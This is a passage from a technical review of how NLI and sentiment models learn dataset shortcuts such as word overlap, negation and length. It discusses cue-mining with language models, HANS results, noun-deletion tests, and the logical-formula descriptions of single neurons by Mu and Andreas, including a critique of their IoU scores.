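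GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked the rules against the examples, and GPT-4o rewrote the faulty ones. After the system discarded duplicates and broken rules, 172 remained. It then ran each rule on the data and kept those that were clearly associated with a label in both the main part of the sample and a separate 30%. It selected the ten of these with the best combination of strength, frequency and precision.

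The odds ratio measures a cue's strength by dividing the odds of a label when the cue is present by the odds when it is absent. One cue is present when the premise contains *always*, *all* or *every* and the hypothesis contains *never*, *none* or *no*. Of the pairs with this cue, 83% were contradictions, which is odds of almost 5 to 1. About a third of the other pairs were contradictions, which is odds of 1 to 2, so the odds ratio is about 10.

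To test whether a particular model uses a cue, GPT-4o edits pairs so that the cue disappears but the correct label stays the same. The rule confirms that the cue is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the edited pair without access to the intended answer. Ravuru and Srivastava then compute the change in the probability that the model gives to the label *y* associated with the cue:

$$\Delta p = p(y \mid \text{edited pair}) - p(y \mid \text{original pair})$$

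They count the cue as used if this probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant. They ran the test on three separately trained copies each of BERT and RoBERTa:

| Cue | Label | Odds ratio | Average Δ*p*, in points | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Both |
| Shared words over 50% of the shorter sentence | Entailment | 3.18 | −13.2 | Both |
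| Shared words over 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.08 | −11.4 | Both |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Both |
| *Never*, *none*, *nothing* or *nowhere* in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | −8.6 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Both |
| *There*, *was*, *is* or *are* in the premise, *no* or *none* in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | BERT |
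| *And*, *but* or *however* in the premise, *never* or *always* in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 | BERT |
| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | BERT |
| *Always*, *all* or *every* in the premise, *never*, *none* or *no* in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither |

BERT used nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa used six, but many of the cues capture similar shortcuts. Three measure word overlap in slightly different ways, one measures length, and the other six are all based on words like *no*, *never* and *always*.

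Ravuru and Srivastava conclude from the last row that a strong association in the data does not guarantee that a model uses it. This is plausible, but the row is weak evidence for it. Removing the cue lowered the probability of contradiction by 7.4 points on average, more than for two of the cues that counted as used. The drop was not significant because the test had only 27 different pairs, compared with 75 or more for those two cues. Ravuru and Srivastava estimate that a test this small would detect an effect of the observed size only about a third of the time, so the result does not establish whether the model uses the cue.

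The edits are also imperfect. In one example, the original hypothesis claims that Nepalese temples never take the pagoda form "because no one knows this construction style". GPT-4o changed it to say that temples "cannot" take this form because the style "is unknown". The edited pair passed because the negation rule lists "can't" but not "cannot", although a reader would still see a negation. Such edits can make a model's reliance on negation look smaller than it is, while others can make it look larger. A human reviewer checked 50 of the NLI edits and found that five had weakened the original relation, for example by changing *never* to *rarely*. The probability of contradiction should fall somewhat after such a change, even in a model that uses no shortcut.

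### Removing the shortcuts

If the search has found real shortcuts, training a model to rely on them less should improve its performance on HANS. In the most successful method, Ravuru and Srivastava trained the main model together with a small model that received only the cues. The main model then gains little from learning what the cues already explain. They also gave more weight to uncommon combinations of cue and label.

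| HANS accuracy | BERT before | BERT after | RoBERTa before | RoBERTa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 52.4% | 65.0% | 74.5% | 78.6% |
| Lexical overlap wrong | 9.5% | 55.5% | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Subsequence wrong | 1.4% | 19.3% | 30.2% | 39.8% |
| Constituent wrong | 5.3% | 34.7% | 40.7% | 55.2% |

BERT lost at most 1.2 points on MNLI. But an improvement on HANS does not confirm that the method found the right cues. Ravuru and Srivastava also tried a simpler version of the training with the ten words with the highest PMI. None of these words measures overlap, yet BERT's accuracy on HANS still rose to 60.5%, compared with 63.8% when the same training used their own cues. They ran the word-based version only once, and results varied widely between runs, so the difference may be due to chance.

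They also ran the search on two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB, where the task is to decide whether a review is favorable. The search found ten cues in each, mostly words like *excellent* and *terrible*, with average odds ratios of about 5. Five of the SST-2 cues and eight of the IMDB cues occurred often enough to test, and BERT used none of them. Removing a cue lowered the probability of its label by less than one point on average.

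Ravuru and Srivastava expected this result, because words that express an opinion are part of the task. The result shows that not every strong correlation passes the test, but it doesn't show that BERT ignores such words. An edit that removes *terrible* has to keep the review unfavorable, so other unfavorable words remain or take its place. A model that counted unfavorable words might therefore not change its answer. Ravuru and Srivastava ran this test on only one copy of one model.

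### Suspected and unsuspected shortcuts

UNMASK weakens the common objection that challenge sets such as HANS find only what their makers suspected, because nobody gave GPT-4o a list of cues to confirm. The search cost less than ten dollars. A later run with an open model, gpt-oss-120b, produced nine of the same ten cues.

On MNLI, however, the search found mostly what researchers already knew. The instructions to GPT-4o gave shared words and length ratios as examples of what a rule could compute. GPT-4o's training data also probably included some of the many papers on NLI artifacts. Rediscovering overlap, negation and length shows that the search works, but it is little evidence that the search would have found them in 2017.

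Results on other data are more encouraging. In online comments labeled as toxic or not, the search found that frequent use of *you* was associated with toxicity, and both models used this cue. It also found a pattern that hardly anyone would have thought to check for. In one part of RewardBench 2, a collection of chatbot answers that people had ranked, the preferred answers more often named a Harry Potter house. Ravuru and Srivastava attribute this to the topics that happened to be in the data, and they did not test whether any model uses it.

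The search can also be early in two of the senses distinguished at the start, because it can propose a cue before anyone has thought of a test for it and needs only the training data to do so. The edits then test whether a trained model uses the cue. They don't require an input on which the model fails, because a change in probability is enough. This leaves less for unit-level explanations to add. They might add most for cues the search cannot find, since it finds only those that a short program can compute. Ravuru and Srivastava list topic, style and other properties of meaning among the things it would miss.

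### Language models on HANS

Unlike BERT and RoBERTa, large language models usually get the NLI task as a written instruction, without training specific to it. At first this did not help on HANS. In *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022), a model with 530 billion parameters scored 51.6% when given only the task and 73.2% when also given several solved examples.

In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) report that GPT-4o scored 82% on HANS without examples, compared with 91% on MNLI. They also report that BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, scored 52% on HANS and answered "entailment" for 94.7% of the pairs. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the best current models would probably score higher.

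Even so, a model can score higher because it answers "no" more readily. When Min and colleagues added a diagram-like representation of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, GPT-4o's score on HANS rose to 87%, but its score on MNLI fell to 75%. The additions made small differences between sentences more prominent, so GPT-4o rejected more pairs in both datasets. This corrected many wrong "entailment" answers on HANS but mostly introduced errors on MNLI.

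Smaller models often still do badly on HANS. *Lost in Inference* (2024) reports that HANS, like MNLI, could still separate stronger from weaker models among six from the Llama 3.1 and Mistral families. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3 1B, which has about a billion parameters, scored 52.3% on HANS, close to chance.

A model that scores near chance might be giving one answer to most questions, so the score alone does not show that it uses word overlap. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, on a different test of negation in NLI, versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 gave the same answer to nearly every question, while Qwen3-8B, Phi-4 Mini and Gemma 3 could do the task.

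### Biases that remain

The most recent evidence on other cues comes from Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, who tested eight language models, including Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7. They deleted all the nouns from each pair and measured how much of a model's performance survived:

$$R = 100\cdot\frac{s_{\text{edited}}-c}{s_{\text{intact}}-c}$$

Here *s* is accuracy and *c* is the accuracy expected from guessing, so *R* is 100 if the model loses no accuracy and 0 if it falls to chance. Where possible, they first corrected for any general preference for one answer. The correction mattered most for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which gave the same answer to 87% of the MNLI pairs without nouns. Its *R* was 22 before the correction and 49 after.

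The seven models that answer directly kept 36% to 70% of their above-chance performance on MNLI without nouns, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, a dataset whose writers tried to fool existing models. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, kept nearly as much on ANLI (38%) as on MNLI (43%).

The models might have done well on MNLI because they had memorized it. To rule this out, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took premises from Wikipedia text written after September 1, 2026, and had two other language models write hypotheses for them. Some hypotheses followed MNLI's instructions, and others followed instructions that excluded the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. After volunteers checked the labels, 168 pairs in MNLI's style and 148 "cue-free" pairs remained.

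| Input | Measure | MNLI style | Cue-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Accuracy | 98–100% | 93–98% |
| Nouns removed | *R* | 50–75 | 37–57 |
| Only nouns and verbs left | *R* | 42–59 | 62–74 |

When nouns were removed from the inputs, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style pairs. When only nouns and verbs were left, the order reversed for all seven models tested. This is consistent with a shortcut based on small words like *not* and *never*, which remain after the first edit but are removed by the second.

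The cues therefore still help current models when other information is missing. It is less clear how much the models rely on them when the pairs are intact. Accuracy on intact pairs was one to five points lower without the cues, which might reflect some reliance, but the cue-free hypotheses were also longer and may have been harder. These hypotheses may also contain other cues, since language models wrote them and Proebsting and Poliak found strong artifacts in such data. A more direct test would use new, intact pairs in which the cue points to the wrong label, as in the earlier example "The dogs are not asleep".

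Other studies find biases that HANS was not built to test. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, a 2025 study of reading comprehension, uses sentences with one clause nested inside another, like the one in its title. It compares sentences that have the same structure but differ in plausibility. Models that reason before answering were more accurate, but they still sometimes chose a plausible meaning over the one the grammar required.

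*LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) reports that language models with up to 70 billion parameters used word frequency as a cue, and that fine-tuning on NLI data made them rely on it more. The cue often works because many entailments replace a specific verb with a more general one, and general verbs tend to be more common. The models did worse when word frequency favored the wrong answer. HANS would not detect this shortcut, because its hypotheses reuse the verbs of their premises.

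## Evidence from describing neurons: logical formulas for an NLI model

Challenge sets and edited inputs test a model only through its outputs. Mu and Andreas (2020) examined the neurons inside an NLI model, searching for a logical formula to describe when each one fires. Their study is the main direct attempt to find NLI shortcuts by describing single neurons. Because the model is small and old, the study is more useful as a test of the method than as evidence about current models.

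### The model and its neurons

The model encodes each sentence as 512 numbers with a BiLSTM, a network that reads the words one at a time in both directions. It then joins the numbers for the premise and the hypothesis, their products and their differences into a list of 2,048. This list passes through two layers of 1,024 neurons each, and an output layer turns the result into a score for each label. Mu and Andreas trained the model on SNLI and studied the second of the two layers.

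By that point the network has combined the two sentences, so a neuron can respond to a relation between them, such as shared words. The neurons also connect directly to the labels. The score for label *c* is

$$s_c = b_c + \sum_n w_{n,c}\,a_n$$

where *a<sub>n</sub>* is the activation of neuron *n*, *w<sub>n,c</sub>* is the weight of its connection to the label, and *b<sub>c</sub>* is a constant. The probability of a label is proportional to *e* raised to its score. A neuron with a positive weight for contradiction therefore makes that answer more likely whenever it fires.

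Mu and Andreas recorded the neurons' activations on 10,000 pairs from SNLI's validation set and counted any activation above zero as firing. Many neurons were "dead", so Mu and Andreas analyzed only those that fired on at least 500 pairs. They don't report how many did, but their statistics on repeated formulas imply about 77, less than 8% of the layer.

### How the search builds a formula

The search starts from a fixed list of concepts, each of which is true or false of any pair. For each of the 2,000 most common words, one concept is true if the word appears in the premise, and another is true if it appears in the hypothesis. Parts of speech, such as nouns and adverbs, also have separate concepts for the premise and the hypothesis. Four more concepts measure word overlap, and are true if the words shared by both sentences make up more than 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of all the distinct words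 in the pair.

To score a formula, the search compares the pairs on which it is true with the pairs on which the neuron fires, using intersection over union (IoU):

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\text{pairs where the neuron fires and the formula is true}}{\text{pairs where the neuron fires, the formula is true, or both}}$$

An IoU of 1 means that the formula is true exactly when the neuron fires, and 0 means that the two never coincide. Suppose that a neuron fires on 100 of 1,000 pairs. With invented counts, the search might improve its description like this:

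| Formula (invented counts) | True on | Neuron also fires on | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis contains *sitting* | 60 | 40 | 40/120 = 0.33 |
| Hypothesis contains *sitting* OR *sleeping* | 110 | 70 | 70/140 = 0.50 |
| The same, AND NOT *sitting* in the premise | 90 | 70 | 70/120 = 0.58 |

Adding *sleeping* covers 30 more firings but introduces 20 more false matches. The exception for the premise then removes 20 false matches without losing any firings.

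Mu and Andreas used a beam search because thousands of concepts form too many combinations to try them all. The search scores every concept on its own and keeps the ten best. It then extends each with further concepts, using AND, OR and NOT, keeps the ten best results, and repeats until the formulas reach a maximum length. A fourth operator, NEIGHBORS, replaces a word with the five words closest to it in GloVe, a collection of word vectors in which words with similar uses lie close together. NEIGHBORS lets the search cover a group, such as words for furniture, in one step.

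Most of the formulas that Mu and Andreas print contain five concepts, but longer formulas fit better. For the NLI model, the average IoU was still rising at 30 concepts, while for the image model they studied, it leveled off at about ten. Short formulas therefore leave out much of what the NLI neurons do.

### Five neurons

Three of these five neurons match cues that researchers already knew:

| Unit | Formula, in words | IoU | Weight: entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
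|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 870 | Premise has *man* and hypothesis doesn't, or hypothesis has *eating*, provided that the premise lacks *woman*; or hypothesis has *dancing* | 0.123 | −0.046 | −0.021 | 0.040 |
| 15 | Hypothesis has *eating*, *sitting*, *sleeping* or *sits*, and premise lacks *sits* | 0.239 | −0.083 | −0.059 | 0.086 |
| 99 | Overlap is above 75%, hypothesis has no adjective and premise lacks *people*; or premise has *basket* or *tv* | 0.118 | 0.043 | −0.029 | −0.021 |
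| 39 | Hypothesis has *nobody*, and premise has no *hair*, adverb or *'s* | 0.465 | −0.117 | −0.053 | 0.047 |
| 473 | Premise has a noun, and hypothesis lacks *sleeping*, *alone* and *nobody* | 0.586 | 0.020 | 0.016 | −0.050 |

Units 15 and 39 push toward contradiction in response to words that people often used when writing contradictions. Unit 99 pushes toward entailment when the premise and hypothesis share most of their words. Mu and Andreas label Unit 870 "gender-sensitive" and Unit 473 "unclear". One pair that strongly activates Unit 870 has a premise about a man working with flowers and a hypothesis about women working with flowers.

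The weights show how much influence a neuron can have. At an activation of 30, about the level of its strongest examples, Unit 15 adds 2.6 to the score for contradiction and subtracts 2.5 from the score for entailment. This multiplies the odds of contradiction over entailment by about 160. Unit 99 has less influence. At an activation of 19, which it reaches on one of its printed examples, it multiplies the odds of entailment over contradiction by about 3.4. So the model uses these neurons, although other neurons can outweigh them.

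Two neurons whose formulas include *not* push the model in opposite directions. Unit 386, whose formula includes *not*, *no* and *only* in the hypothesis, pushes toward contradiction with a weight of 0.060, as the known shortcut would suggest. Unit 362, whose formula includes *not* along with *outdoors*, *outside*, *near* and *there*, pushes away from contradiction with a weight of −0.062. A reader who saw only one of these descriptions could reach the wrong conclusion about what the model does with *not*. Finding the net effect requires adding up the contributions of all the neurons or simply running the model.

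Parts of the formulas also look accidental. It is hard to see why a neuron for word overlap should respond to baskets and televisions. The search picks the best of a very large number of combinations, and Mu and Andreas scored each formula on the same 10,000 pairs that they used to find it. Some concepts may have been included only because they happened to fit a few of those pairs. Scoring the formulas on new pairs would show how much of each one still describes the neuron.

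### What the IoU scores mean

The paper does not include the checks in this part or the next. This part's checks need only the paper's published contents and some arithmetic, while the next part's also use other researchers' counts of how often "nobody" occurs in SNLI.

An IoU is easier to interpret after conversion to F1, the combination of precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,\mathrm{IoU}}{1+\mathrm{IoU}}$$

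Unit 99's IoU of 0.118 is equivalent to an F1 of 0.21. If the formula is true on as many pairs as the neuron fires on, only 21% of the firings match the formula, and the other 79% happen for reasons it doesn't describe. But the same IoU could also arise if the neuron fired on 1,000 pairs and the formula were true on only 125, with about 119 pairs in common. The formula would then almost always be right when it applied, but would cover only 12% of the firings. The IoU doesn't distinguish these cases, though someone looking for shortcuts would want to know which one holds.

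Some of the printed examples also don't satisfy their unit's formula. One example for Unit 99 pairs the premise "A woman in a light blue jacket is riding a bike" with the hypothesis "A women in a jacket riding a bike". These share five of their ten distinct words, so their overlap is 50% by the paper's definition, and the formula is false. One example for Unit 870 has *guy* in the premise and *woman* in the hypothesis. That unit's formula is also false, because it requires the word *man*. The informal labels "high overlap" and "gender-sensitive" fit these pairs better than the formulas do.

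Unit 99's exact formula and its informal label can lead to different predictions about mistakes. The HANS pair "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor" shares four of its six distinct words, or 67%. The formula is false for this pair, so a reader who took it literally would not expect the neuron to cause an error on it, but a reader who relied on the informal label would.

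An IoU can also be high by chance. If a neuron fires on a fraction *p* of all pairs, and an unrelated formula is true on a fraction *q*, their expected IoU is

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{\text{chance}} = \frac{pq}{p+q-pq}$$

| Neuron fires on | Unrelated formula is true on | IoU by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.03 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.11 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.33 |
| 58% | 98% | 0.57 |

The last row probably resembles Unit 473. Nearly every photo caption contains a noun, and few hypotheses contain *sleeping*, *alone* or *nobody*, so its formula is true of almost all pairs. The IoU of such a formula is close to the neuron's firing rate, whether or not the formula and the neuron are related. Unit 473 has the highest score of the five, yet Mu and Andreas say that their concepts do not explain it well. The three excluded words may be the only informative part of the formula. They all suggest contradiction,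 and the neuron makes the model less likely to predict contradiction, so it may stop firing when a contradiction seems likely.

Other neurons follow the same pattern. The paper's appendix lists neurons in numerical order, without selecting the most striking. Units 390, 280, 16 and 382 have some of the highest scores there, from 0.375 to 0.422, and their formulas all depend heavily on the presence of a noun or a preposition. Unit 98, whose formula names *swimming*, *riding* and *running*, scores only 0.127, and unit 70, whose formula includes *nobody*, *sitting* and *cat*, scores 0.164. Someone who read only the highest-scoring formulas would miss some of the clearest shortcuts.

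Other measures avoid this problem. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) lists more than ten measures that researchers have used, including precision, recall and correlation. The correlation between a neuron's firing and an unrelated formula is about zero, however often the neuron fires or the formula is true.

### How often the "nobody" neuron fires

Unit 39 does not fit the rule that a neuron must fire on at least 500 pairs, although its specific formula and fairly high IoU make it look like the study's best evidence. Poliak and colleagues counted "Nobody" 52 times in SNLI hypotheses, apparently in a part of the dataset with about 10,000 pairs. Proebsting and Poliak's count in a larger sample is equivalent to about 44 per 10,000.

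A formula's IoU cannot exceed the number of pairs on which it is true divided by the number on which the neuron fires. If Unit 39 fired on 500 pairs and its formula were true on 52, the IoU could be at most 0.10. For the IoU to reach 0.465, the neuron can fire on at most about 112 pairs. Unit 39 therefore seems to fall well below the cutoff, and Mu and Andreas may have chosen some examples from outside their main group of neurons. The appendix does not settle this because it omits neurons already shown in the main text.

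The description of Unit 39 may still be right, but its exceptions for *hair*, adverbs and *'s* would then depend on a handful of pairs. The cutoff is a larger concern for using the method as a detector. Most of SNLI's individual cue words are rare, so a neuron that responded to just one of them would rarely fire, and the cutoff would exclude it.

### Simple formulas and accuracy

Mu and Andreas also asked whether neurons with well-fitting formulas help the model. For each neuron, they measured the model's accuracy on the pairs that made it fire and compared this with the IoU of its best three-concept formula. The correlation was −0.60, so the model tended to do worse when neurons with higher IoU were active. In the image model, the correlation was 0.31.

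Their explanation is that image concepts such as "tennis court" are relevant to recognizing a scene, whereas a few words are never enough to decide whether one sentence entails another. A neuron that fits a simple rule about words would be following a spurious correlation, and the model would make more mistakes when that neuron fired. If this were right, a high IoU could itself be a sign of a shortcut.

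However, the accuracy was measured on SNLI's own validation pairs, where the shortcuts usually work. Gururangan and colleagues split SNLI's test pairs by whether a hypothesis-only classifier could label them correctly, and models did much better on the pairs it could. Every "Nobody" that Poliak and colleagues counted was in a contradiction. So a neuron that fires on such cues should mostly be active when the model is right, which would push the correlation in the opposite direction.

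Differences in how often neurons fire could instead explain the negative correlation between IoU and accuracy. A neuron that fires on most pairs can get a high IoU from a formula that is nearly always true, and the model's accuracy on those pairs will be close to its overall average. A neuron that fires only on obvious contradictions may get a low IoU even though the model is highly accurate on those pairs. A mix of such neurons would produce a negative correlation even if none of the formulas described a harmful shortcut.

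This would also explain the paper's finding that the correlation is strongest for short formulas. When the search could use only one concept, it chose "the premise has a noun" for 17 neurons and "the hypothesis has a noun" for 14. Together these are about 40% of the neurons analyzed, so many of the scores for short formulas depend on very common concepts.

Differences between the labels are another possible cause. The appendix's examples for the high-scoring Units 16 and 382 are all neutral pairs, while those for the low-scoring Units 70 and 98 are all contradictions. If the model is less accurate on neutral pairs, accuracy would fall as IoU rose. To test these alternatives, researchers could calculate the correlation separately for each label and compare neurons with similar firing rates. Without these tests, the correlation of −0.60 is weak evidence that easily described neurons harm the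 model.

### Copy-paste adversarial examples

If a description is right, it should help people predict mistakes. Mu and Andreas used four of their formulas to edit SNLI pairs by hand. They call the results "copy-paste" adversarial examples, because a person can make them by inserting or removing a few words:

| Unit | Original pair | Edit | Correct label | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | Three women prepare a meal in a kitchen. / The ladies are cooking. | Hypothesis becomes "Nobody but the ladies are cooking." | Entailment → neutral | Entailment → contradiction |
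| 133 | 5 women sit around a table doing some crafts. / 5 women sit around a table. | Hypothesis gains "near a couch" | Entailment → neutral | Entailment → contradiction |
| 15 | A blond woman with two golf balls in her hand reaches into the hole. / A blond woman is sitting down. | Premise loses the part about reaching into the hole | Contradiction → neutral | Contradiction, unchanged |
| 941 | Two people are sitting in a station. / A couple of people are inside and not standing. | In the premise, "station" becomes "pool" | Entailment → neutral | Entailment, unchanged |

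Unit 133 responds to words whose GloVe embeddings are close to that of *couch* and to words such as *indoors*, and it pushes the model toward predicting contradiction. Unit 941 responds to words including *inside* and *indoors*, and it pushes the model toward predicting entailment.

In the first two examples, the new word changes the model's answer to the one the neuron favors, as the description predicts. The last two examples are less specific evidence, because the model keeps its old answer when the premise changes, which would also happen if it relied too little on the premise for any other reason.

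These cases are selected, and Mu and Andreas do not report how many edits they tried, so the examples show that such mistakes exist but not how often a formula leads to one. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that accepted the paper, made the same complaint about this part of it: "tantalizing examples, but no large-scale measurements".

The examples also don't test an equally unusual word that no formula mentions. That comparison would show whether the model is sensitive to *nobody* in particular or to odd sentences in general. Inserting *nobody* also changes the activations of many neurons at once, so Unit 39 might account for only part of the switch to contradiction. To measure its share, researchers would need to switch it off and run the edited pair again.

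### What the formulas found first

Earlier work had identified the best-known shortcuts in the study. Mu and Andreas included the overlap concepts to look for a shortcut that McCoy and colleagues had demonstrated with HANS. *Sleeping* and *nobody* were the two words most associated with contradiction on the list that Gururangan and colleagues published in 2018, a match that Mu and Andreas point out. For these cues, examining neurons confirmed that a model had learned shortcuts that the data and tests had already suggested.

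In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) had also used single words to make models fail. They searched for triggers, which are words that push a model toward a chosen answer when added to any input. The search uses gradients, which measure how the output would respond to a small change in the input, and does not require anyone to describe a neuron. The triggers cut a model's accuracy on entailed SNLI pairs from 89.94% to 0.55%.

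*Nobody* works as such a trigger. *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks* (2024) reports that adding it to entailed pairs made contradiction the most common answer, with a score of 0.96, apparently the share of pairs given that answer. Two randomly chosen words, *diners* and *hands*, scored 0.47 and 0.38 for their most common answers. These scores probably overstate the fault, because adding *nobody* to a hypothesis can make it false, and contradiction is then the correct answer. Mu and Andreas avoided this problem by working out the new label for each edit, which is also why they have four examples instead of thousands.

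Their study's formulas did, however, identify particular neurons that respond to *nobody*, and the weights show which way each one pushes the model's answer. A word list shows only that *nobody* predicts contradiction in the data, and a trigger shows only that the word changes the model's answer. Unlike trigger searches and challenge sets, the formulas give researchers specific neurons to switch off or follow through training.

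The formulas can also combine conditions on the premise and the hypothesis. The cue in Unit 870 is that the premise contains the word *man* and the hypothesis does not. A hypothesis-only baseline could not find this cue. Someone could find it by counting pairs of words, but only if they had thought to count them. It is less clear whether the cue is a shortcut. If the premise describes a man and the hypothesis describes a woman doing the same thing, the mismatch is a fair reason to suspect a contradiction. But the formula would also be true if the hypothesis just called the man a *person*, and then the mismatch would be a poor reason.

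The study gives some support to the second of the three senses of "before", that an explanation can reveal a shortcut before anyone has seen an input on which the model fails. Mu and Andreas found their formulas using ordinary validation pairs and then wrote pairs on which the model failed. The support is limited to a few selected cases, and the trigger search did not need known failures to start from either. The result is mixed for the first sense. Nobody had to suspect a particular word, because the list included the 2,000 most common ones, but the search could find an overlap shortcut only because someone had thought to add overlap. The study does not address the third sense, because it examines the model only after training.

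Mu and Andreas warn that the lack of an explanation does not prove that a model lacks a bias. A formula cannot include a property that is missing from the list of concepts, and descriptions of single neurons cannot reveal a concept that is spread over many neurons. Mu and Andreas also caution against treating a formula as proof of what causes the model's decisions.

### Later searches for better formulas

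Later work has addressed two of these weaknesses, but only for image models. One is that a beam search can miss the best formula, because it might discard a concept that scores poorly alone but well in combination with another. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026) introduces a search that always finds the formula with the highest IoU, given a list of concepts, a maximum length and some limits on how concepts can combine.

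Their method avoids trying every combination by estimating how high the IoU could rise from extending a partial formula, then dropping formulas that cannot beat the best one so far. To make these estimates, it separates the places in an image that have only one concept from those that have several. Where there is only one, the effect of adding a concept to the formula is easy to calculate exactly. Where concepts overlap, the method uses upper and lower bounds. The search takes about as long as an exhaustive beam search.

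La Rosa and Gilpin found that 10% to 40% of the formulas from earlier beam searches were not the best available when concepts overlapped. Concepts overlap constantly in NLI because every pair contains many words and parts of speech, so the formulas for NLI neurons may have the same problem. Nobody has yet applied the method to text. A better search would still not correct for chance. It would find the formula with the highest IoU even if that formula were true of nearly every pair, and it might fit chance patterns in the 10,000 pairs even more closely.

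The other weakness is the fixed list of concepts. For images, people had to mark by hand where each concept appears, so the search could use only concepts from the few datasets with such markings. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) lets the user supply any list of concepts. A segmentation model then labels each part of an image with one of them. The user can read the resulting formulas, add or remove concepts, and run the search again.

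They also divide each neuron's activations into five ranges, from weak to strong, and find a separate formula for each. Mu and Andreas treated every activation above zero in the NLI model alike, which may be one reason some of their formulas fail on strongly activating examples. In an image model, the formulas from automatic marking fit about as well as those from human marking. The average IoU for the strongest activations was 0.079 with automatic marking and 0.070 with human marking. For the weakest, it was 0.212 with automatic marking and 0.219 with human marking.

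This framework covers only vision. An equivalent for NLI would need a model that could judge whether a sentence pair has a property such as "the hypothesis adds a motive", which no list of single words captures. Even then, the user of La Rosa and Gilpin's approach has to name the concepts, so it would make a suspicion easier to check but would not necessarily help the user form one. Users don't have to name concepts when a language model writes the descriptions, but someone then has to check whether the descriptions are accurate.

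## Evidence on whether descriptions of neurons and features are accurate

To describe a unit, researchers give a language model the texts that activated the unit most strongly and prompt the model to describe what they have in common. The description might identify a pattern no one suspected, such as "hypotheses that add a motive", and so could reveal a shortcut before anyone has thought of a test for it. But each description is a guess based on a small sample of texts and can mislead in several ways.

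### Writing a description and scoring it

The standard procedure for writing and scoring descriptions comes from *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, a 2023 OpenAI project by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues. Researchers run the model on a large body of text and record the unit's activation on every token. They show some of the passages with the strongest activations to an "explainer", a language model that writes a short description. A second language model, the "simulator", uses only the description to predict the unit's activations on new passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is 1 for a perfect prediction and about 0 for a useless one.

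In a simpler version, a judge model predicts only whether the unit fires somewhere in a passage. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents describe neurons in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A judge using these descriptions distinguished passages that made a neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy.

This is less precise than it sounds if the neuron rarely fires. Suppose the neuron fires in 1% of passages and the judge is wrong about 5% of the passages that make it fire and 5% of those that don't. Out of 10,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 of the 100 that make the neuron fire, but would also flag 495 of the other 9,900. Only 16% of the flagged passages would make the neuron fire.

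A wrong description can also score well when the comparison is random text. Imagine a unit in an NLI model that fires on every contradiction, but most strongly when the hypothesis contains a negation. An explainer given only the strongest examples might produce the description "negation in the hypothesis". A judge could use it to tell the strongest examples from random pairs almost perfectly, because few random hypotheses contain a negation. The mistake would appear only on near misses, such as the hypothesis about the couch, which is a contradiction without a negation, or "The dogs are not asleep", which has a negation but is entailed.

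Tigges and colleagues also ran harder tests. In one, they switched neurons off and substituted activations that a model had predicted from the descriptions. This repaired 73% of the damage that a substitution could repair. It worked where the neurons were strongly active. In another test, they used the descriptions to write texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Success shows that a description captures something that excites the neuron, though the neuron may respond to other things too.

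### Descriptions that change with the data

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues showed that a BERT neuron can seem to represent one simple concept on one dataset and a different concept on another. Each dataset covers only a narrow range of English sentences, so the sentences in it that activate the neuron most may share a property that has little to do with what the neuron responds to in general.

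SNLI is also narrow, because its premises are all photo captions. A unit described as "people sleeping" based on SNLI examples might respond to any state that rules out activity, but the difference would rarely show up in captions. This is a problem for anyone trying to find a shortcut before seeing the model fail, because they have only ordinary pairs to base the description on, and it has to hold on unusual ones.

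Huang and colleagues then tested the descriptions that GPT-4 had written for GPT-2 XL neurons in the OpenAI project. Under their strict standard, a description is accurate only if the neuron fires on exactly the inputs that the description picks out. Even the highest-scoring descriptions had high error rates. They also changed the neurons' activations to see whether the model would treat the described concept differently, and found little or no effect.

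These results concern old models and an early explainer. Later researchers used stronger explainers, moved from neurons to SAE features, and began to check what a unit does as well as when it fires. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, argue that strong activations can show only which texts a feature occurs with, not what would change if the feature were switched off. They calculate directly from the model's weights which output tokens each feature makes more likely. They count a feature as having a word-like meaning if its top ten tokens resemble each other and its influence is concentrated on few tokens.

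By this standard, about a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models had a word-like meaning, although the share depends on where Liu and Deng set their thresholds. To check the calculation, they switched off features with word-like meanings in one Gemma model and one Llama model. In 88% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the layer, switching off one of these features changed the score of its top token more than switching off a similar-sized feature without a word-like meaning did.

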